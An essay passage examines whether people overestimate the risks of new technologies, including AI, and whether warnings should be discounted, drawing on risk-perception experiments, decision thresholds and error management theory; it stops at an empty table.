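# Do people overestimate catastrophic risk from new technologies, and should warnings be discounted?

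## The argument for discounting warnings, and the distinctions it needs

For about a century, scientists, politicians and campaigners have warned that some new technology may bring disaster on a whole society. Early warnings concerned bomber aircraft, and later ones concerned nuclear weapons, industrial pollution, computer software and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these disasters never happened. Some people conclude that warners tend to overestimate risk, so listeners should discount a new warning by assigning the disaster a lower probability than the warner states or implies. Others answer that a society that reasons this way will eventually ignore a real danger.

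People usually make the argument by comparison. The essay *the doomers were right* recounts that the computer scientist Yann LeCun likened fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Those fears did exist. In a history of coffeehouses, Jessica Pearce Rotondi describes Ottoman sultans who kept banning them and lifting the bans until well after 1700, because dissidents met there, and says that coffeehouses later alarmed the kings of Europe. Coffee is now just a drink, and by this reasoning people will one day smile at the fear of AI too.

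The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a much fuller case in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is reporting little more than personal confidence. He thinks these estimates are too high, because frightening scenarios come easily to mind and commentators earn a reputation for seriousness by sounding grave. His main example is the Y2K bug, the worry that software which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Organisations spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and Pinker says that many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no trouble either. He puts the fear that AI will annihilate humanity in the same category.

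Pinker also argues that needless alarm does harm. On his account, fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of an Iraqi bomb served to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that alarm may make people fatalistic, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore look after themselves and those they love.

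Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most past warnings about new technologies proved wrong.
2. They proved wrong in one direction: the people who gave them overestimated the danger.
3. The new warning belongs to the same class as the old ones.
4. A listener should therefore give the danger a lower probability than the warner does, even before studying the case.

Coffee is weak evidence for discounting warnings. It is a single case, it has little in common with AI, and the kings may not even have overestimated the risk. They feared sedition, and people did organise in coffeehouses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

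### One failed fear and a general tendency

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that a single failed fear proves nothing. He parodied the reasoning as the claim that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly believed that halibut are not fish. Everyone already knew that people had sometimes worried needlessly, he argued, so another example doesn't help anyone judge whether AI is more like coffee, which people feared needlessly, or tobacco, which they feared too little.

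Alexander then considered three ways the comparison might work. The first is that technologies seldom go wrong, but the people who make the comparison also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that the world has never ended, so predictions of its end have a poor record, but most of the stock examples concern mass death rather than the end of the world, and mass death has happened often. The third is that the example shows that confident people can be mistaken. That would refute someone who claimed to be certain of disaster, but hardly anyone does. Alexander noted that his own side used an argument of the same form as the coffee story, and that he had once approved of it. To answer people who call superintelligence impossible, those worried about AI tell the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy less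 than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

Two of Alexander's readings are more promising. In the first, the example persuades listeners by reminding them of many past panics. But most people can also remember dangers that were taken too lightly, such as leaded petrol and OxyContin, so someone would have to show that people worry too much more often than they worry too little. Alexander doubted that anyone had shown this or perhaps ever could. In the second, the example is one modest piece of evidence among many, and how much it should move a listener depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker went looking for fears that didn't come true, they were bound to find one, so the example is almost no evidence. If the speaker picked a past fear at random and it happened not to have come true, the listener should shift a little.

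A careful sceptic can accept all of this and reply that coffee was only an illustration of the broader claim that people lean towards apocalyptic thinking and overrate the threat from anything new. Exceptions don't refute a claim about a tendency, just as one tall woman doesn't refute the claim that men are taller on average. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) attributes the tendency to negativity bias, a readiness to look for problems whether or not they exist, and suggests that wary ancestors survived better than relaxed ones on the savannah. Ben Landau-Taylor gives a social explanation in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), writing that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

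This argument is stronger, but it needs better evidence. *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) granted that AI might suddenly exterminate humanity but complained that people gave this scenario far too much credence, given how far it was from all prior experience. In a discussion of Hanson's statement on the forum LessWrong, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one commenter similarly argued that people had predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies, and that nearly all of these predictions had proved exaggerated or false. A second commenter asked the first for the full list, and replied that plenty of people have also wrongly predicted that a technology would improve life or come to nothing, and that different groups probably err in different directions. The second commenter added that the people warning about AI are mostly technically skilled and like technology, so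 the record of other kinds of warner may be a poor guide to their reliability, and asked why the psychology of people who discuss a technology should count for more than facts about the technology.

The demand for a list is fair, but it applies equally to people who say that societies usually underreact, and they have no list either. Neither side can build one from memory, because people remember some warnings and forget others. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that almost no expert predicted an ice age in the 1970s and that most scientific papers of the decade predicted warming, so global cooling, a favourite example, barely existed as an expert warning. Several people have since compiled catalogues of past alarms, but their results disagree.

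The two camps disagree less than the coffee quarrel suggests. Pinker calls climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved problems, and he gives separate reasons for his view of AI, including that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate anyone. Landau-Taylor, in his Palladium essay, tells readers to judge each prediction on its technical merits. On the other side, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which warns that AI will kill everyone, answers the question *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?* with "Yes", then adds that some of the dangers are real and that only the details of a case can settle which. The camps still disagree about how much a listener should believe a warning before looking at those details, and how strong the details must be to change the listener's mind.

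### Forecasts, records and reference classes

Much of the confusion comes from treating warnings as forecasts. "There is a 10% probability of ice on this road before six tomorrow morning" is a forecast because it gives an event, a date and a number. "Watch out, the roads could be treacherous" is a warning, which has no number and is meant to make someone act. Research on armed conflict makes a similar distinction. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) argue for separating signs of a coming conflict from warnings about it, and *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* defines a warning as early if it leaves time to try to prevent the conflict. Because warnings are meant to prompt action, they are often conditional. Someone who says that a dam will burst unless engineers repair it is not wrong if the engineers repair it and it holds.

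Warnings can fail in two ways, with different consequences. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that turns out to be minor or nonexistent. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned of, or whose warning nobody acted on. *Rock is Strong*, an essay on rules of thumb that almost always work, describes a security guard in a shop that might be robbed once in a decade or two. Whenever he hears a noise and gets up to check, it is the wind. If he stops getting up, he will be right on nearly every night of his career, but he will miss the one robbery he was there to stop.

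Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, she is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them and overestimates the chance of rain if it rains on only ten. Testing calibration requires stated probabilities and many cases, and most public warnings about technology provide neither.

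A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable cases. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* introduces the idea with a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a neighbour's description of a man named Steve makes him sound like a librarian, and the reader has to guess whether he is a librarian or a farmer. Say there are twenty farmers for every librarian, and the description fits half of all librarians but only a tenth of farmers. Then for every two librarians there are forty farmers, of whom four fit the description, against one fitting librarian. Steve is four times as likely to be a farmer. The most respectable form of the argument for discounting has this structure. Alexander states it, as a possible reading of the economist Tyler Cowen's views on AI, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*: things that kill all of humanity are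 very rare, so it would take a strong argument to move anyone far from that low starting point. (Alexander himself put the risk from AI at 33%.)

A claim that something is rare depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and that choice can settle the answer in advance. Hanson compared AI with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. In those transitions, he said, large parts of the world of the time took off together, and no small part suddenly exterminated the rest. Even people who agree on the cases may disagree about what happened in them. A commenter in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* saw the reverse in the same three transitions: perhaps a few thousand early humans in one part of East Africa went on to take over the planet, and the other hominids are gone apart from some shared genes. Another commenter said that three cases are very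 few to extrapolate from anyway.

### When a small probability justifies a precaution

Meteorologists have a simple model for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather prediction, credits to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. A precaution costs C whether or not the bad event comes. Without the precaution, the event would cause a loss L that the precaution could have prevented. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average and acting costs C, so acting pays when

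p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the action threshold, and it depends on the person deciding, not on the weather. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a forecast with a 10% chance of precipitation, where only people whose ratio is below 10% should take precautions. Those who take precautions and those who don't can therefore both be responding correctly to the same forecast.

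*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the model to icy roads. In an invented example, treating a road costs £1,000 a night and ice on an untreated road causes £20,000 of damage, so the threshold for treatment is a 5% chance of ice. Ice forms on ten nights in every hundred. A council with no forecast can only compare the threshold with this base rate, as *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) explains. Since 10% is more than 5%, its best policy is to treat the road every night. Over a hundred nights that costs £100,000, including treatment on ninety nights when no ice would have formed, but doing nothing would cost £200,000.

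Suppose a forecaster examines a hundred unrelated technologies and accurately gives each a 5% probability of causing a disaster. A precaution against each would cost 1 unit and the disaster would cost 100, so the threshold for warning is 1% and she warns about all hundred. If nobody listens, about five disasters happen, at a cost of 500 units, whereas taking every precaution would have cost 100. About ninety-five of her warnings come to nothing, and a journalist could accurately report each one, even though the forecaster overestimated none of the risks.

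A second forecaster gives each of the same hundred technologies a 50% probability. He also warns a hundred times, and the same ninety-five warnings come to nothing, so he has overestimated tenfold. We can distinguish the two forecasters only by their stated probabilities, not by counting failed warnings, and a typical public warning doesn't include a probability. A listener learns only that the warner's probability exceeded the warner's threshold for warning, without learning either number. This leaves a serious gap between the first two steps of the argument for discounting. Even if most past warnings came to nothing, it doesn't follow that the people who gave them believed anything false. The evolutionary story about wary ancestors has the same gap, since jumping at every rustle in the grass is sensible when jumping takes little effort and a lion can kill you.

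None of this vindicates the warners, because the first forecaster's defence depends on precautions having a low cost. If each precaution cost 20 units instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 20%, and acting on her hundred warnings would cost 2,000 units to prevent 500 units of loss. Her advice would then be terrible, though her probabilities would be as accurate as before. Pinker's point about Iraq is an argument about C, the cost of the precaution. So is Hanson's complaint that regulation driven by fears of nuclear disaster has for seventy years kept nuclear power from most of what it could have done. A listener who accepts these arguments has a reason to refuse the precaution, but no reason to think the danger less likely than the warner said.

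The formula also gives little guidance when the loss is human extinction. As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, until almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any expense. Hanson objects to this reasoning among people who worry about AI, and compares it to Pascal's wager. For losses this large, the decision depends on whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a million, and Pinker thinks nobody is in a position to give such numbers.

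## Experiments and surveys on how people judge unfamiliar dangers

Pinker takes his explanation for inflated estimates, that frightening scenarios come easily to mind, from laboratory psychology. In the early 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can remember or imagine it, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Newspapers report murders but seldom report deaths from diabetes, so if they are right, people should overestimate how common murder is. Psychologists can check this against government counts of deaths.

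### Judged and actual causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, listed 41 causes of death in the United States and paid people in Eugene, Oregon, to judge how common they were. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes, picking the likelier cause in each pair and estimating how many times likelier it was. They usually picked correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some very large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students judged deaths from accidents to be 25 times as common as deaths from strokes.

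A wrong answer about a pair doesn't show which of the two causes the person misjudged, so the researchers asked another 74 students to estimate yearly deaths from individual causes. They told 40 of these students that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives some of the estimates as geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme answers.

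| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, group told about motor accidents | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students overestimated most rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. Because catastrophes are rare, this is the study's best evidence for discounting warnings, but the pattern can arise without fear. A student who has only a vague idea of the numbers, and guesses somewhere in the hundreds or thousands for most causes, will put botulism far too high and heart disease far too low. The reference figure also affected the estimates. Students who had heard the larger one gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Overestimation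 turned into underestimation at about 800 deaths a year in their group and about 250 in the other, and one group overestimated deaths from lightning while the other underestimated them.

Using this result to discount a warning is also circular. The result implies that people overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones. To know whether to adjust the warning's estimate up or down, a listener would already need to know roughly how likely the danger is, which is what the listener was trying to find out.

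The study is better known for the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. Yet both groups greatly underestimated deaths from homicide, as the table shows. When Lichtenstein and colleagues called homicide overestimated, they meant that the students put it higher than their answers for other causes of similar frequency would predict. Later writers often dropped that qualification. A 2004 summary, which Pachur (2024) quotes in *The perception of dramatic risks*, lists fire and homicide among the causes whose frequency people overestimate, though both groups of students underestimated deaths from each. Relative to the general pattern, the students underestimated deaths from smallpox vaccination, one of the few technologies on the list, putting them at about a fifth of the predicted number.

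Pachur also tested the claim about drama. He searched 816 articles that cited the original study and found two later ones that had collected both judgments and measures of media coverage for the same causes, one with 45 participants in Germany and the other with 85 in Switzerland. He sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic, using the original researchers' descriptions, and compared each cause's rank in people's judgments with its true rank. In the 1978 data he found moderate evidence that people ranked dramatic causes too high. Those data were about eight times as probable if drama made a difference as if it didn't. The data from each later study were between four and fifteen times as probable if drama made no difference, depending on the dataset and the measure of drama. When he pooled all three datasets, the data were at least five times as probable if drama made no difference.

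The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three datasets. In 1975 the local paper in Eugene reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides over 184 sampled days, although suicide was more common. But readers in the later studies didn't seem to adopt this distortion. The number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments much better than media coverage did. For example, a twenty-year-old who underestimates deaths from stroke may not know anyone who has had one. Hakes describes earlier analyses consistent with this, in which people's beliefs about death rates depended strongly on how many years of life a cause takes and how relevant it is to their age group.

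Pachur compared ranks, so his analysis can't show whether people overestimate rare causes of death as a group, and it doesn't count against the finding that estimates are squeezed towards the middle. It does undermine Pinker's mechanism, at least for familiar ways of dying, because people can apparently see many reports of murder without concluding that murder is as common as the reports.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

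A new technology has no yearly death toll to look up, so the more relevant experiments ask how risky a technology seems. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues developed the standard method in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). Participants rate a set of activities and technologies for overall risk, and then rate each on scales such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and how well science understands it. In the original study, 76 participants from the League of Women Voters rated 30 items, including bicycles, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. According to the abstract, the participants generally thought current levels of risk were unacceptably high.

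Answers on the nine scales fell into two clusters. The first, which the researchers called dread, covered risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, covered risks that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. New technologies can easily score high on both, which is why people cite this work to explain panics about them.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online, and dropped eight who hadn't read the instructions. Participants rated the risk of dying from each of 30 items, giving the least risky a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. The ranking had barely changed in almost forty years, but dread counted for more than it had in the 1970s. Nuclear power averaged 64, behind only handguns at 77. Smoking averaged 56 and motor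 vehicles 50.

People may not have meant those scores as estimates of deaths, which would be absurd because cars and cigarettes kill vastly more people than nuclear power. In related work in the late 1970s, Slovic's group asked laypeople how many deaths each technology would cause in an average year. Respondents gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all but still rated it the riskiest. They expected an average year to be safe and feared a disastrous one. It is sensible to call a low chance of something terrible a risk, but we can't tell from a score of 64 whether people overestimated that chance.

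*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports rankings in which League members and students put nuclear power first of the thirty, while a small group of risk professionals put it twentieth. But the professionals thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the laypeople did. If the professionals were right, a uniform discount on public fears would have improved the laypeople's judgment of nuclear power but worsened their judgment of the other four.

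The evidence is also correlational. People who dread a technology rate it as riskier, but they may dread it because they think it is risky, and a comparison across thirty items can't distinguish between these explanations. Showing that feelings change judgments of risk requires an experiment that changes people's feelings.

### Liking, disliking and the affect heuristic

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general feeling of liking or disliking, which psychologists call affect. Someone who dislikes pesticides will then judge them dangerous and not very useful. The researchers argued that risk and benefit should tend to go together in the world, because society has little reason to permit something that is both dangerous and useless. Several earlier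 studies, however, had found that people tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. The researchers included *How safe is safe enough?* among these studies, although its abstract reports little systematic relationship between perceived risk and benefit.

In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 technologies and activities for risk and for benefit. Half had about five seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown, on the theory that hurried people rely more on feelings. The correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline significant, on a one-sided test.

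The second experiment is more informative because it changed what people knew. Students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a paragraph about either the risk or the benefit of each, and rated them again. One paragraph presented nuclear power's safety record favorably and contained nothing about its usefulness. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

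The averages obscure many individual cases in which the effect did not appear. A paragraph changed the rating it was meant to change in only half of the attempts. In that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore changed as the theory predicts in fewer than a quarter of all attempts. Feelings do seem to carry over from one judgment to the other, but in many cases they don't.

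The affect heuristic predicts that people who dislike a technology will judge its risks too high and that people who like it will judge them too low, so even a strong effect doesn't imply that people overestimate risk in general. To correct for it, a listener would need to know how the person giving the warning feels about the technology. If the people who warn about AI mostly like technology, as the LessWrong commenter claimed, the affect heuristic is a reason to raise their estimates.

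### Why a decision weight is not a belief

Another finding that people cite for overestimation comes from gambling experiments. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 25 graduate students a series of gambles with stated probabilities and asked which sure amounts they would take instead. From the choices they estimated how much weight people give to an outcome with probability p. For losses their formula is

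w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.0417. The bottom is (0.0417 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69), or about 1.051. The weight is therefore about 0.040, so a typical participant treated a 1% chance of losing money roughly as if it counted for 4%. A 50% chance counted for about 45%.

This weight, four times the stated probability, describes how much the loss influenced the participants' choice. It doesn't show that they overestimated the danger, because the experimenters told them that the probability was 1% and nothing suggests that they disbelieved it. The council with the icy road should treat it only when the chance of ice is above 5%. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance, an official who behaves as the 1992 estimates predict gives it a weight of about 8% and sends out the gritters, spending £1,000 to avoid an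 average loss of £600 (3% of £20,000). She does this even though she correctly believes that the chance of ice is 3%.

Her stated probability contains no error, so dividing it by three to correct for her overweighting would be a mistake. Probability weighting is a reason to reconsider her decision to treat the road. Similarly, a person who hears a well-founded 1% warning might reasonably worry about overreacting to it, but that worry is about their own choice and is no reason to think the warner's figure is too high.

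The formula is also untested in the range that matters most for catastrophes. It implies that people give a one-in-a-million chance about 72 times its proper weight, but the smallest probability in the experiment was 1%, and the stakes were at most a few hundred dollars. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky expected behaviour to be less regular at extremely small probabilities, which people may either overweight or ignore.

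### Rare events that people ignore

Most people learn about risks from experience, such as crossing roads or building houses on flood plains, rather than from stated percentages. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared these two ways of learning in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Some participants read a description of two gambles, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Others saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then made one choice that counted.

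In one problem, two groups faced the same choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who read a description of the options, 64% took the certain loss, as one would expect if they gave the rare loss extra weight. Only 28% of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons did so.

Part of the explanation is that people stopped pressing early. They typically pressed the two buttons about fifteen times in total, so perhaps seven times for the risky one. Someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event that happens 10% of the time. People who never saw the event weren't necessarily reasoning badly, because the risky button had been harmless every time they pressed it. Someone who has lived next to a dam for twenty years without a flood is in a similar position, though a flood is far rarer.

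Both halves of the experiment are relevant to new technologies. People who read a warning are relying on a description and may give a small chance too much weight, while people who have used the technology for years without an accident are relying on experience and may give it too little. The experiment does not show how a society will respond when it has both the warning and the years without an accident.

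Insurance choices test how people weigh rare disasters when real money is at stake. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked what makes people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In laboratory games that their group had run in the 1970s, people bought insurance against likely small losses more readily than against unlikely large ones, even when the average loss was the same. People who generally overweighted rare disasters would have done the opposite. In *Disaster Insurance Protection*, Kunreuther and colleagues (1978) surveyed about 3,000 American homeowners in flood- or earthquake-prone areas and found that many had no cover, although the federal government heavily subsidised flood policies.

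Homeowners may go without flood insurance because they are short of money, distrust insurers or expect the government to pay for rebuilding. Failing to insure therefore doesn't prove that they underestimate the risk, just as giving a risk too much weight in a choice doesn't prove that someone overestimates its likelihood. But the insurance evidence does rule out the simple view that people always spend too much on remote dangers.

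People also tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events*, asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones such as illness and divorce. They couldn't all be right, because a class as a whole can't have a lower risk than its own average.

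Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, objected that Weinstein's result could come from the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose a disease will strike five students in a hundred, and every student knows who will get it. Ninety-five will truthfully report that their risk is below average. The other five face twenty times the average risk, but if the answer sheet only goes up to five times the average, their answers can't balance out the rest, and the class will look optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. The objection weakens the evidence for the bias but doesn't show that people are free of it. Weinstein's students were also comparing their own risk with other people's, a comparison that doesn't apply to a disaster that strikes a whole society.

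### Surveys about AI, and dangers without a death rate

Recent surveys have found a gap between the public and experts over AI that resembles the old one over nuclear power. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

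The survey shows that the public and the experts feel differently about AI, but it doesn't establish which group is closer to the truth or whether the public overestimates the risk. "More concerned than excited" isn't a probability, and someone can be concerned about losing a job without thinking about a worldwide disaster at all. The experts' answers also can't serve as the true value, as death statistics did in the Oregon experiments. The experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it, and based on the affect heuristic, we would expect people who like a technology to see less danger in it.

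The laboratory findings can be extended only so far, because researchers need a known death rate to measure the error in people's estimates. Psychologists could say that a student overestimated deaths from botulism only because they knew it killed two people a year. They had that figure because botulism is familiar, recurs every year and kills few enough people at a time for officials to keep counting. No such figure exists for a technology that might cause an unprecedented disaster. Researchers can measure how much dread the technology arouses, but they can't calculate how far people's estimates of the danger are wrong.

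The participants also differ from the people who give warnings. Most were students, League members or online volunteers who answered dozens of questions about things they had never studied, for a small payment or course credit. An engineer who spends months studying how a reactor could fail may share their biases, have worse ones, or have learned to avoid them. She also has a career and a reputation to protect, and knows that people may act on what she says. Questionnaires about tornadoes don't reproduce those pressures. Testing her judgment would require comparing her own forecasts, with probabilities and dates, to what happened.

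## Theories of why public warnings may exceed the danger

Even if an engineer judges a danger correctly, the public may hear too many warnings about it, or warnings that are too strong. She may warn of an unlikely danger because failing to warn of a real one would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Reporters may quote a more worried colleague instead of her. People who pass the warning on may gain by making it stronger, although others gain by playing it down.

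### Unequal costs of error

Manufacturers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to react to burnt toast because a false alarm is only a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill people. The evolutionary biologist Randolph Nesse argues in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) that natural selection has made the body's defences, including panic, pain and vomiting, similarly sensitive for the same reason.

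His example is an animal that hears a noise and has to decide whether to run. Running uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while a lion attack would do harm equal to a loss of 10,000 calories. The animal should therefore run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%, which is the action threshold C / L again. Suppose it hears a thousand noises that each have a 1% chance of coming from a lion. Running every time uses 100,000 calories, and 990 of the runs are unnecessary. Never running leads to an equal loss, because ten lions attack. If the chance is 2% instead, the animal does far better to run, although 98 of every 100 runs will still be unnecessary.

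Nesse writes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, and an animal that also runs from clearer signs of a lion will be right more often. Nesse recalls on his website that he could not at first believe his calculations. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Fear and Overreaction* (2009), quotes a passage in which Nesse calls the overresponsiveness of many defences "an illusion".

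A person who warns the public is in the same position as the animal if missing a real disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as taking a needless precaution. If she warns only of dangers that have about a 1% chance of happening, roughly 99 in 100 of her warnings will be false alarms. As with the forecaster who examined a hundred technologies, that record doesn't by itself show that she overestimated the dangers.

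Acting on an unlikely danger can make sense even when a miss is only a few times worse than a false alarm. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) calculates how probable a person must think a danger is before she should act, for any ratio between the harms of the two errors. If the errors are equally bad, she should act when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, 25% is enough, and if it is nine times as bad, 10%. The paper subtracts the burden of the precaution from the harm of a miss, so a ratio of three corresponds to C / L = 1/4. Going from fifty times as bad to a hundred lowers the threshold only from about 2% to about 1%, so even a modest inequality accounts for much of the caution.

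Nesse's animal can know that there is probably no lion and run anyway. In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed that evolution sometimes makes the belief itself inaccurate. According to their error management theory, if one kind of mistake was consistently worse for our ancestors than the opposite kind, natural selection may have favoured people whose beliefs leaned towards the less harmful mistake. They were studying courtship, and argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest while women underestimate men's intention to commit to a long relationship. *The evolution of error* (2013), a review by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, including Haselton, suggests that the theory fits most if not all psychological biases.

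Whether to discount a warning depends on which account is right, because a discount corrects a distorted belief but not a cautious choice. A pedestrian who can estimate the odds can look both ways without believing that a car is coming. Johnson and colleagues think that evolution often produced a distorted belief instead, because brains are poor at tracking probabilities and a bias may be faster and take less effort than a calculation. That reasoning applies better to someone who hears a rustle in the grass than to an engineer who has months and a computer. The theory also predicts false optimism wherever boldness was more beneficial than caution, and the review cites overconfidence as an example. The people building a new technology often have the most to gain from it, so on this theory they could easily underestimate the danger.

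McKay and Efferson complain that researchers often infer a false belief from a lopsided pattern of behaviour. They imagine the actor George Clooney approaching women in a bar. Suppose he knows that only 2% of women would welcome him, but thinks even a 1% chance is worth taking. He will approach every woman and get slapped 98% of the time, although his beliefs are accurate. Similarly, we can't tell from a person's behaviour alone whether she has become more cautious because she thinks a danger is likelier, because she thinks it would be worse, or because she has only now realised that ignoring a real danger does more harm than guarding against a false one.

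Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate these influences in an experiment. Raising the penalty for one error changed people's choices, as expected. But a prompt meant to trigger a supposed evolved bias towards seeing a conscious agent behind events had no detectable effect, so the experiment supports only the simple effect of penalties on choices. One failed prompt can't refute the theory, and their mathematical model suggests that a moderate bias would be hard to detect in behaviour because evidence usually still moves beliefs in the right direction.

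Comparing a warner's stated probabilities with what happened is the direct way to tell caution from overestimation. It would also help to see how she responds when the consequences of a false alarm get worse. If she issues fewer warnings but her stated probabilities stay the same, then how often she warned depended on how likely a danger had to be before she would warn about it.

Nesse's rule also has a limit, because it treats each noise as a separate decision. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) modelled an animal that repeatedly chooses between feeding and fleeing. It loses one unit of energy each step, gains two whenever it feeds, and dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present. When the researchers raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20%, the best policy was to require stronger evidence before fleeing. An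 animal that fled from every suspicious noise would starve or have to feed later, in the same danger but with less energy.

A government that hears a hundred warnings faces a similar problem if it must fund all the precautions from one budget. Each precaution might be worth its cost on its own, but the government might be unable to afford them all. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* makes a related criticism of the advice "better safe than sorry", which it says is sometimes the opposite of what policymakers should seek.

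People have already argued over where scientists should set the threshold for warnings. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis in which Stephen Pacala and others concluded that environmental scientists sound too few alarms, because inaction costs much more than action. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in *Environmental Scientists Must Stop Crying Wolf* that alarmism is very bad for science and society. It compared such alarmism to the plot of a C. S. Lewis novel in which a research institute requires a young scientist to lie. The comparison fits only if scientists who want to warn more often also inflate their numbers, because a scientist who describes a 1% risk as a 1% risk hasn't lied.

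### The most worried of many analysts

Suppose twenty analysts independently study a technology whose true chance of causing a disaster is 1%. All of them make errors, but none leans towards alarm or reassurance. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), are a convenient measure of these errors because an error then multiplies or divides the odds and can't push an estimate below zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of analysts will give estimates between 0.4% and 2.7%, and an analyst is as likely to be above 1% as below it.

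The log-odds of 1% are ln(0.01 / 0.99), or about −4.60. The largest of twenty draws from this bell curve averages 1.87, so the most worried analyst typically arrives at −4.60 + 1.87 = −2.73, or a probability of about 6%. If reporters interview only her, their readers see a figure six times too high, although she was honest and her method was no more biased than anyone else's. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

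The least worried of the twenty analysts typically arrives at −4.60 − 1.87 = −6.47, or about 0.2%. A company that wants an expert to calm its customers will prefer him. With more analysts, the highest and lowest estimates move further apart.

| Number of analysts | Typical highest estimate | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
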